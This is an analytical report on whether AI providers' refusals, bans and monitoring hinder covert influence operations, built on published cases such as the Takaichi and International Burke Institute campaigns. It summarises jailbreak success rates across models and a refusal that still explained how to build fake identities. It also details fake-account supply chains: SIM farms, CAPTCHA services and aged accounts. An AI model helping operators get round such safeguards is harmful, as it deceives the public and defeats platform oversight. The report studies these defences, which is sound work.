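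The gap between hosted and open-weight models matters more for safeguards. The Chinese user who reported on the Takaichi campaign said that teams in the same province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but writing a short, angry comment doesn't require the most capable model. When the hosted and open-weight models are equally reliable, the right-hand side of Musser's inequality is zero, so monitoring can raise the operator's costs by no more than the cost of setting up the replacement.

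Assuming that every draft has the same chance of detection was always a simplification, and it fits poorly when providers monitor whole accounts. Six hundred comments from one account carry a different risk than six hundred spread over thirty accounts. The penalty has also become harder to estimate. An operator who has built a workflow around one model may need far more than two hours to rebuild it. But an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates, whom Anthropic also banned, ran a persona and its master instructions on a private platform, where they could have survived the ban.

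Musser also doubted that operators always choose the cheapest option. Some settle for a tool that is good enough, and a failed attempt with one model may put them off using models altogether. Later evidence supports that doubt. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team and a second group that OpenAI banned, both probably in China, used ChatGPT even though Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI couldn't tell why. A cost model can't show how often operators do switch.

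### Finding the expensive stage

The budget formula shows that a safeguard has the most effect on an expensive stage, but not which stage is expensive. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding such stages in cyberattacks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, argue that some stages have been so expensive that only well-resourced groups could carry out complex attacks. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. They think the main danger of AI is a "cost collapse" at these stages.

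Their method has four steps:

1. Assemble a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The team used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, to choose seven patterns.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that give attackers the most trouble. The team studied timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
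3. Test how far a model reduces the cost of those stages, by measuring the time it takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges in a trial, including only one of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. The score doesn't show what current models can do, but the method can be repeated with new ones.

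Much of this method would suit influence operations. Researchers could assemble a basket of typical campaigns, estimate what each of the seven stages costs, and time a small team on the expensive tasks with and without a model. To judge a safeguard, they would also have to give the team the best alternative tool. Uplift in this sense means how much better, faster or cheaper an operation runs with a given model than with the best alternative. Anthropic defines uplift more broadly, as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. A provider that blocks its own model can't remove all of this broader uplift if the operator has another model.

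Getting the data would be a bigger problem. Google could draw on detailed reconstructions of breaches from its security company Mandiant, whereas Musser had to estimate propagandists' costs from a few job advertisements and news stories. The tests are also harder to score, because a laboratory can observe whether a model breaks into a test system but can't establish whether a fake nurse would have changed a town's vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at 86 papers on generative AI and found only nine that claimed to measure its impact, all through surveys or one-off laboratory experiments on narrow topics.

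A bottleneck also matters less in an influence operation, because operators can often skip a stage that becomes too expensive. If accounts do cost more than writing, a language model may help relatively little with the most expensive stage. The analysis would still be useful, because it would show the provider that its safeguards had little assistance to remove at that stage.

### The Breakout Scale

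Measuring the burden on the operator doesn't show whether anyone saw the material. To assess that, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which is based on how many platforms an operation appears on and how many communities of like-minded people it reaches. Traditional media count as platforms. Nimmo later gave examples of each level in a chapter of a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

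1. **Category One:** The material stays in one community on one platform. Anthropic gave this rating to a Kenyan campaign that used Claude to produce tweets in batches of exactly 50, because it found no sign that they had reached real people.
2. **Category Two:** The material appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform. A Russian operation called Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them.
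3. **Category Three:** Several communities share the material on several platforms. Spamouflage reached this level in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela began to pick up its content.
4. **Category Four:** Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically, even if they don't endorse it. In 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* illustrated a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets that came from Internet Research Agency accounts.
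5. **Category Five:** A celebrity, politician or other high-profile person amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online, which took the operation straight from Category Two to Category Five.
6. **Category Six:** The operation leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence. Pakistan's government, for example, summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation known as Indian Chronicles. Nimmo's later version also includes operations that pose a credible risk of such an effect.

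The scale measures potential impact. An operation has to reach people to persuade them, but they may not care about what they see. A long campaign can move between categories, so Nimmo recommends rating its individual moments. Spamouflage usually stayed at Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers.

An operation can be placed in a high category without reaching a large audience. OpenAI placed a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites appeared to have published some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The categories are ranks, so a drop from Four to Two doesn't mean an operation lost half its impact.

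*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works best for operations meant to go viral, and less well for those that build relationships or settle into a community. In the Emirati operation, for example, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where influencing a few diplomats might matter more than reaching a million viewers. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three for its social media activity and couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares the scale with two other measures, the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework, and notes that such frameworks use different terms for impact.

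### What the published cases leave out

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. That total doesn't show what share of operators the company catches, because there is no count of the ones it missed.

Providers' choices about what to publish also skew the public record. Nimmo suggests that investigators may do better to keep monitoring a Category One or Two operation than to expose it immediately, since publicity can help it spread. If providers always followed that advice, the record would include too few failed operations. But they have other reasons to publish. In June 2026, OpenAI described a Category One campaign whose posts had drawn little or no reaction. Accounts connected to the campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and OpenAI considered an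 attack on a company in a strategically important industry worth reporting.

Operators' documents are another uncertain source, because staff have an incentive to impress their superiors and contractors want to win business. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, drafted proposals for covert campaigns in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. The user behind the Takaichi reports claimed that a harassment campaign had led X to restrict the account of a dissident, Hui Bo. OpenAI could see that the account was restricted but couldn't confirm why.

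Less flattering claims are easier to believe, because a user has little reason to invent them for a boss. The same user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

Operations that never start are the hardest to count. If a consultancy reads a provider's rules and never uses its model, the provider's records won't show whether the consultancy abandoned its campaign or downloaded an open-weight model instead. When a user goes silent after a refusal, the provider also can't tell whether the user gave up or continued without its model. If the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi hadn't returned to have a report polished, OpenAI might have had no reason to think that the campaign had gone ahead.

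## Does refusing to help with planning and fake accounts stop an operation?

A model's refusal to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the best-documented public case, did not stop the operation. The user later brought a progress report to the same model, which allowed OpenAI to search social media for the campaign's posts and compare them with what the user had written.

### The campaign against Takaichi

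Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The request that ChatGPT refused in mid-October 2025 already contained six elements:

1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Criticise her position on immigration, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and local internet users to build up pressure over the cost of living.
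4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

After the refusal, the user stopped sending requests for a while. The status report from the end of October covered the first five elements in the same order and left out Inner Mongolia. The user also wrote that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

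That phrase was rare enough for OpenAI's investigators to trace. They found it in posts from late October onward on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, alongside memes that linked Takaichi to the far right or criticized the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. One Pixiv account had made all its posts on 27 October, and a YouTube channel that used the hashtag opened the same day. In November, the operators apparently switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. They also began attacking Takaichi in English after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

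Platforms reportedly removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, and most of the tweets OpenAI could still find had no engagement.

### What the refusal achieved

The user had already outlined the plan when the model refused to advise on it. The status report followed that outline so closely that the missing advice can't have changed the campaign's basic design much. The refusal is also unlikely to be why the campaign dropped Inner Mongolia, since positive comments about a region are easy to write without help.

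Most of the campaign's new accounts date from late October. The refusal may have delayed the team by two weeks, or the team may have already planned to start then. The clumsy first hashtag is the only hint that the refusal made the campaign worse. A model with good Japanese might have corrected it, but the user may not have planned to ask about hashtags, and the team seems to have fixed the problem within a few weeks.

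The small audience is weak evidence that the refusal worked, because new accounts have few followers and the same unit's other posts rarely reached many people either.

Press reports made stronger claims than OpenAI's written report about how the team replaced ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign had probably used Chinese models running on local machines, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reported that another model had likely helped with the preparation. OpenAI's report concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account were labeled as AI-generated, and they don't appear to come from OpenAI's models. The team therefore probably had another image generator, but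 it could have finished the plan without any AI.

The operation had a large staff. The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and, in one report, counted 300 operators in a single province. Other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. Many of those tactics need little from a language model. Operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, forged documents from an American county court to get an account removed, and put up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. They also created accounts in dissidents' names on the social network Bluesky, so that the names would be taken if the dissidents moved there.

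OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but some of it matches public evidence. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI also found five Bluesky accounts impersonating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024. The organisation behind these operations had therefore probably been active for at least two years before the model refused to help with this one.

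OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that such a case should be judged more by "institutional capacity" than by how many people saw the posts. By that measure the refusal achieved very little, because the staff, accounts and working methods remained. A refusal might do more against a beginner who has no colleagues to ask and no earlier campaign to copy, but the published cases include no clear example.

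### Ordinary requests

The Takaichi case was unusually easy to judge because the user named the target and explained the deception. Most planning requests include neither detail. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that malicious actors most often use language models to do research and fix technical problems, as "standard users" do. Influence operators used Google's models for research, writing, adapting material to local audiences and help with code, but Google saw no resulting breakthrough in what their campaigns could do.

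A user linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, as a student might. Another group, probably in China, was writing to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, inviting them to paid consultations. It asked about US federal office locations, the number of federal employees in each state and professional forums for people in finance, and ChatGPT pointed it to public sources. When one of the group's users wanted to install software that swaps faces on live video, the model answered with information from the software's public website and documentation, as CyberScoop also reported. If the model had refused these requests, the group would have had to spend some time with a search engine. Job seekers, journalists and hobbyists with the same questions would also have been refused.

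A model can also answer only part of a request. In June 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it named the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. The accounts probably belonged to people in China whose work supported the government's interests. One user described the social media accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated posts. The group asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online that would automatically copy "harmful" posts by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for analysis and send out warnings. According to OpenAI, the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but didn't suggest how to collect it.

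That was a reasonable place to draw the line. Advice on storage is much the same for a surveillance system as for a library catalogue, while copying the posts of selected people is what makes the system useful for surveillance. The effect on the group is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone built the system. Companies already sell software that collects public posts for brands tracking complaints, and the group could also have asked for the missing part separately, as a programming exercise with no mention of "key persons".

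The same difficulty applies to the tools for running fake accounts. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team asked for code to automate logins, which software testers also write, and requests for translation and web design are even more common. Scheduled posting doesn't require custom code. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) connected fake accounts to a commercial automation service that already had links to the social networks. Once set up, the service published posts without further human work. A model that refused to help with any component of such a system would be of little use to an honest web developer.

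### What a persona needs besides a biography

Operators can use a language model to invent a persona's name, job and opinions, but they can also get these in other ways. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign built around the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community with an address in Israel. Its website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and also to make logos for related Telegram channels. If ChatGPT had refused those requests, the institute would still have had its website, articles and claimed experts.

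Real people can also make a false front convincing. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported a Latin American case in which Russian operators seem to have controlled a research centre through an invented identity. The centre's local staff did genuine research, apparently without knowing who employed them.

Social media accounts also need things that no text model supplies, beginning with a phone number. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone to check that a real person is registering. Vendors get around this with racks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms: the customer rents a number just long enough to receive the code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what these vendors charge, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The accompanying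 paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. These were the average prices of one verification in the year to July 2025:

| By country of the phone number | Price | By platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
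| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Instagram | $0.10 |

At these prices, the Takaichi team could have verified 200 replacement accounts for about $990 with Japanese numbers or $20 with British ones. It would seldom have needed Japanese numbers, because X and Facebook users can't see which country's number was used to register an account. Numbers are visible on WhatsApp and Telegram, so an operation there needs local ones. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but it found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

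These figures may not apply directly to a police unit. Anton Dek, who led the study with Roozenbeek, says state actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller vendors. The index is a better guide for a private consultancy with no SIM cards of its own.

Finished accounts can cost even less than the average verification, probably because sellers use the cheapest phone numbers they can find. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts cost an average of about one euro cent on Instagram and X, and between seven and nine cents on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook.

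A cheap account may not work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as business lines, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's, but a vendor needs banks of hardware to use thousands of them.

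Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tried to register accounts automatically, using paid services for the phone and email checks. TikTok and YouTube didn't require a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually did, but an outside service could solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts as soon as they were created. The researchers then bought likes, comments and followers, and tracked the 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. After five weeks, X had removed 82% of the accounts on its platform, while TikTok had removed only 4%. The average across seven platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. These were spam accounts, so carefully maintained personas may well last longer.

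An account with a history is therefore more useful to an operation than a new one. The accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT alongside the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X apparently suspended them without help from OpenAI. By contrast, one account that attacked Takaichi in November 2025 existed long before the model refused to help with the plan. It was insulting the dissident Li Ying in January, then posted nothing for ten months.

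Operators who don't want to wait can buy that history. *SecuritySnack*, published by the internet domain research company DomainTools, lists a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that already have 1,000 followers and a shop selling trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought accounts ready to run advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and paid much more for them than for ordinary accounts.

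An operator also has to hide where the accounts connect from, since some platforms block a network address after a failed registration. SIM farms also sell this service, routing customers' traffic through mobile networks. Customers usually pay in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten payments that the NATO centre's researchers had made to vendors and could reliably trace only four, because the other six passed through services that pool many customers' money. One vendor, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in just over two years.

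British phone numbers for the sixty accounts in the container terminal campaign would cost about $6. Chatting about football for a month to make the accounts look real would take far more staff time than buying the numbers. An AI provider has some influence over the chatting if the consultancy uses a hosted model for it, but none over the supply of phone numbers.

Governments can influence the market for fake account verifications. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Japanese verifications cost almost fifty times as much as British ones, a much larger gap than a model could create by declining to write biographies. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms. Russia has banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications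 with Russian numbers. Vendors operating from Russia still sell numbers from other countries, so an operator whose accounts can come from any country can choose another.

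## Does refusing to write propaganda reduce how much is written?

AI providers can decide whether their models will write an article or a comment, though they can't stop operators from buying phone numbers. Some models refuse nearly every request that looks like election disinformation, while others accept most of them. Even a model that refuses reliably in a test may do little to reduce the amount of propaganda, because operators can leave incriminating details out of a request or get the text elsewhere.

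### How often models refuse

The DisElect test measured how models respond when a user simply asks for election disinformation. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) sent 2,200 requests to each of 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Half the requests involved false voting information for British towns, such as the claim that a library card counts as voter ID. The other half involved claims about 50 members of parliament, such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds. The requests covered four steps of an operation: the opening of a news article, a biography for a Twitter account, a tweet complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the tweet.

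Across all 13 models, 6.8% of the answers about voting and 12.4% of those about politicians were outright refusals. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of either set. About a fifth of the answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, for example by staying neutral when the request was for a complaint. The five oldest models produced most of these evasive answers and most of the garbled ones, so weak ability probably explains them better than caution.

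Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones differ widely. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tested eight of the newer models. Each score below is the share of prompts that got a model to produce text against the rules, so lower scores mean more resistance. "Other harmful content" covers subjects such as weapons, drugs and hate speech.

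| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI, with refusal training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

These figures aren't comparable with DisElect's, because the testers were trying to get round the models' refusals. Plain harmful requests succeeded only 12% of the time. The study also doesn't give the number of prompts behind each score.

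Judging by the gap between the two columns, several developers seem to have trained their models much harder against helping with weapons than against writing political falsehoods, which left an operator little resistance to remove for misinformation. Qwen3 produced misinformation in response to most prompts but almost never produced the other harmful content. Huihui AI, an open-weight model whose safety training somebody had removed, scored 44 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on other harmful content but only about six points higher on misinformation. Even Huihui AI did not produce misinformation for a fifth of the misinformation prompts, so the scores must partly reflect something other than refusals, such as answers that broke no rule.

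Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports results from the company's regular test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of the harmful requests safely (one failure in 300) and refused none of the legitimate ones. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. Four other recent Claude models scored between 88% and 93%, with similar margins, so the test can't show which model is best.

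It also cannot show whether the models have improved since April 2026, because Anthropic introduced a new set of election conversations in July. In April, Opus 4.7 scored 94% in a test of conversations about influence operations. One later comparison suggests a decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model handled extended conversations about influence operations worse than its predecessor, Opus 5. Its results on election requests were also slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

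More companies have released AI models than have made public commitments about elections. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* compared the three companies' statements and found that no other major platform had yet published one about generative AI in the elections.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A political comment is usually lawful and harmless by itself, since the deception lies in who posts it and how often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text they requested in their test looks innocent, and they don't argue that models should have refused all of it. For example, one set of requests concerned a member of parliament who had approved a nuclear power station in their own constituency. A local newspaper might print that story, and residents might well complain about it.

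A laboratory can count a refusal as correct only if the request reveals its purpose. Anthropic bases its harmful test requests on patterns it has observed in real use, so the tests cover only patterns that somebody recognised. They are unlikely to reflect an operator who asks for one comment about lorries, then another about fish. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team got its comments about electricity bills from ChatGPT in much the same way.

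Refusal rates also don't show how hard it is to find another model that will comply. The three models that refused most often in DisElect differed in what they refused. For the voting requests, Williams and colleagues ranked the operation's four steps by how often each model refused them, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was zero. A request that one model refuses may therefore succeed with another.

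Figures from real use can also miss propaganda requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting, while requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. That would be only five conversations in a sample of this size, so the estimate is rough. It is also likely to be too low, because an operator's request for a single ordinary comment would look like any other political conversation.

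### Requests worth refusing anyway

Some requests are harmful regardless of who makes them. A notice with the wrong voting date can keep people from voting whether a foreign consultancy or a local prankster posts it. A forged court document or an invented statement in a real official's name is also deceptive, and a model can detect the deception without information about the publisher. Few honest users need a finished forgery, so refusing does the public little harm. An operator may still get the material elsewhere, but refusing stops people who don't bother to look for an alternative.

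Requests for large numbers of comments are harder to judge. The Kenyan campaign that used Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50 could have passed for a press office that wanted drafts to choose from. A request for 50 tweets from 50 named voters, each with a different job and reason for supporting the same candidate, would be much harder to explain. If the model refuses, the operator can ask for the tweets one at a time. That takes longer unless the operator automates it, and it gives the provider more requests in which to notice a pattern.

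A model is best able to refuse when it is given the whole plan. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would plan and run an influence campaign by themselves, and the versions with safeguards refused nearly every task. An operator has to reveal the deception at some point to have a model do the entire job, but not to get a single paragraph.

Refusing only part of a request can protect the public and still help the user. Anthropic describes a novelist who asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in which a caller deceives voters about polling places. The model helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that it would work just as well outside the novel. The novelist went without a few lines of dialogue, which were the only part a real caller could have used.

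The same model was less careful with another user, who repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. It never supplied the list, but while explaining its refusals it described how to make one. Anthropic acknowledged that this description could make the task easier. A test that checked only whether the model produced the list would have counted this as a successful refusal.

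### What honest users lose

Political campaigners make many of the same requests as influence operators, such as for a sharper version of a speech, a reply to an opponent's claim or a complaint in the words of a typical voter. Satirists write made-up quotes for politicians, and journalists may ask for a translation of a forged article so that they can debunk it. A model that refuses every request that resembles propaganda will also refuse these people.

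DisElect included 50 good-faith questions about elections, and the older models that refused harmful requests generally refused some of these as well. All three models that refused often were more likely to refuse a request to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse requests targeting Labour politicians than Conservatives, and women than men. During a campaign, a safeguard that behaves this way would give one side more help than the other.

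The latest Claude models do much better on the election test. None refused more than 0.67% of legitimate requests, the rate for Fable 5 on the consumer app. Anthropic also tests political requests more generally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of these, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. It was also more even-handed, partly because it treated requests for humorous stories with a political message more equally.

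Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because honest users far outnumber rule-breakers. In Anthropic's sample of real conversations, discussions of elections outnumbered recognised violations by about 250 to one. If a stricter model wrongly refused just 1% of those discussions, it would turn away two or three honest users for every recognised violation. That might be worthwhile to prevent a forged voting notice, but not to block a comment that the operator could write by hand in a few minutes.

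### What AI writing adds

AI-written text was already hard to recognise in 2024. In three experiments, Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of human and AI text from an imagined disinformation campaign and asked which was which. Participants mistook text from each of nine of the 13 models for human writing more than half the time. The highest rates were 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both above the rate for the human text shown beside them.

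The models did worse with local material. Across all 13 models, participants judged 53% of the text to be human-written when it attacked a politician from the left, but only 44% when it announced a false change to a London election date. Foreign operators have long struggled with local knowledge, and these models hadn't fully solved that problem. Ordinary readers may be easier to fool than the participants, since nobody has told them to look for AI text.

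Propaganda that passes for human writing isn't necessarily persuasive. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion with 8,221 American adults in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They had GPT-3 write new articles making the same central claims as six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia or Iran. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions to the model, picked the best results or did both, the AI articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

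The experiment measured agreement immediately after reading, among people the researchers had asked to read the article. Most of a real operation's audience would scroll past it. The result shows that an old model could write propaganda nearly as convincing as people's with far less work, not that AI writes more convincing propaganda than people do. An operator who loses access to a model would therefore mostly lose time and money.

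More capable models may not change this much for short written messages. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 language models in which the larger ones were only marginally more persuasive, mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote more coherently. The advantage may be larger when a model argues with someone in a live conversation.

A refusal might add little to an operator's costs if another model can write the articles. One Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost roughly $4,500 a month. Williams and colleagues calculated that Gemini could write the same number for 30 cents. Running Llama 3 on a rented machine would cost $9. Neither figure includes staff time for checking the articles. If Gemini refused every request, an operator who could switch to Llama 3 would pay less than $9 more per month, while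 one who had to hire human writers would pay thousands of dollars more.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories from other publications. It then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In the researchers' survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

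This is better evidence of how operators benefit from AI than a laboratory test, because the people running the site chose the tool and the task themselves. But it comes from a single site, and its owners might have expanded it anyway, for example because they had more money or a new assignment. A comparison over time can't fully separate such causes from the effect of the model. More articles also don't guarantee more readers.

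DCWeekly's case suggests that it is hard to stop such work through refusals. The site used a hosted model, so the provider had a chance to intervene. But students, marketers and legitimate news sites also ask models to rewrite articles. A model could reasonably decline if the instructions called for a false claim or a concealed political slant, but the operator could ask for a neutral rewrite and then add the slant by hand.

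### Copied articles at the International Burke Institute

Operators produced propaganda in bulk long before they had language models. During the 2016 US election campaign, according to figures cited by Williams and colleagues, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak. Other operators have pasted the same message into many accounts, sometimes with a few words changed. Copying takes little effort, but readers and platforms can spot the repetition when they see several versions together. A language model makes it easier to avoid that repetition, which matters more for comments than for website articles.

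The International Burke Institute, the Russian campaign's supposed expert community, needed little original writing, since 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copies. Some were years old, and the site credited some to the wrong people. For example, it attributed an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at Nottingham instead of its real author, an emeritus professor at Bradford. Copying real scholarship gave the site a seriousness that would have taken considerable effort to imitate, and it didn't require an AI model.

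Some people didn't know the site had published their work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) spoke to one of its listed experts, George Washington University professor Susan Ariel Aaronson, for *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The site had posted a genuine article of hers, but she said she had no connection with the institute. It also listed experts who had died before it existed. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the name on one misattributed article to that of a real author. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove it cooperated with them. OpenAI couldn't establish how the operators in Russia were connected to the institute or to the few people in Israel who appeared to represent it.

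The site's more openly political material didn't come from ChatGPT either. It included hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union, and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that somebody had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

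When the operators had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute, they told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. They also had it write replies to real Substack users, often ending with an invitation to follow the institute. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine and the German government and called for better relations with Russia.

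Refusing all of these requests might have made the promotion clumsier. The description of "American Observer", a Telegram channel whose profile picture an operator had ChatGPT make, included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Without a fluent model, more of the campaign's posts might have read like that and made more readers suspicious. But the operators could have used another model or a better translation service, and awkward English doesn't seem to have kept followers away. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, while the posts that ChatGPT wrote for other platforms typically got few views. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

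## Can an AI company limit how far the content travels?

The number of people who see a post depends heavily on which account publishes it, and an AI provider has no control over that. In February 2026, OpenAI described "Fish Food", a group of ChatGPT accounts it had banned that were linked to the pro-Russian media network Rybar. The main user had the model write batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

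The same model wrote both tweets from the same instructions, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. If that is right, refusing the prompt would have denied the operator seven tweets that somebody could have typed in a few minutes. Suspending the largest account, which only X could do, would have taken away an audience that is much harder to replace.

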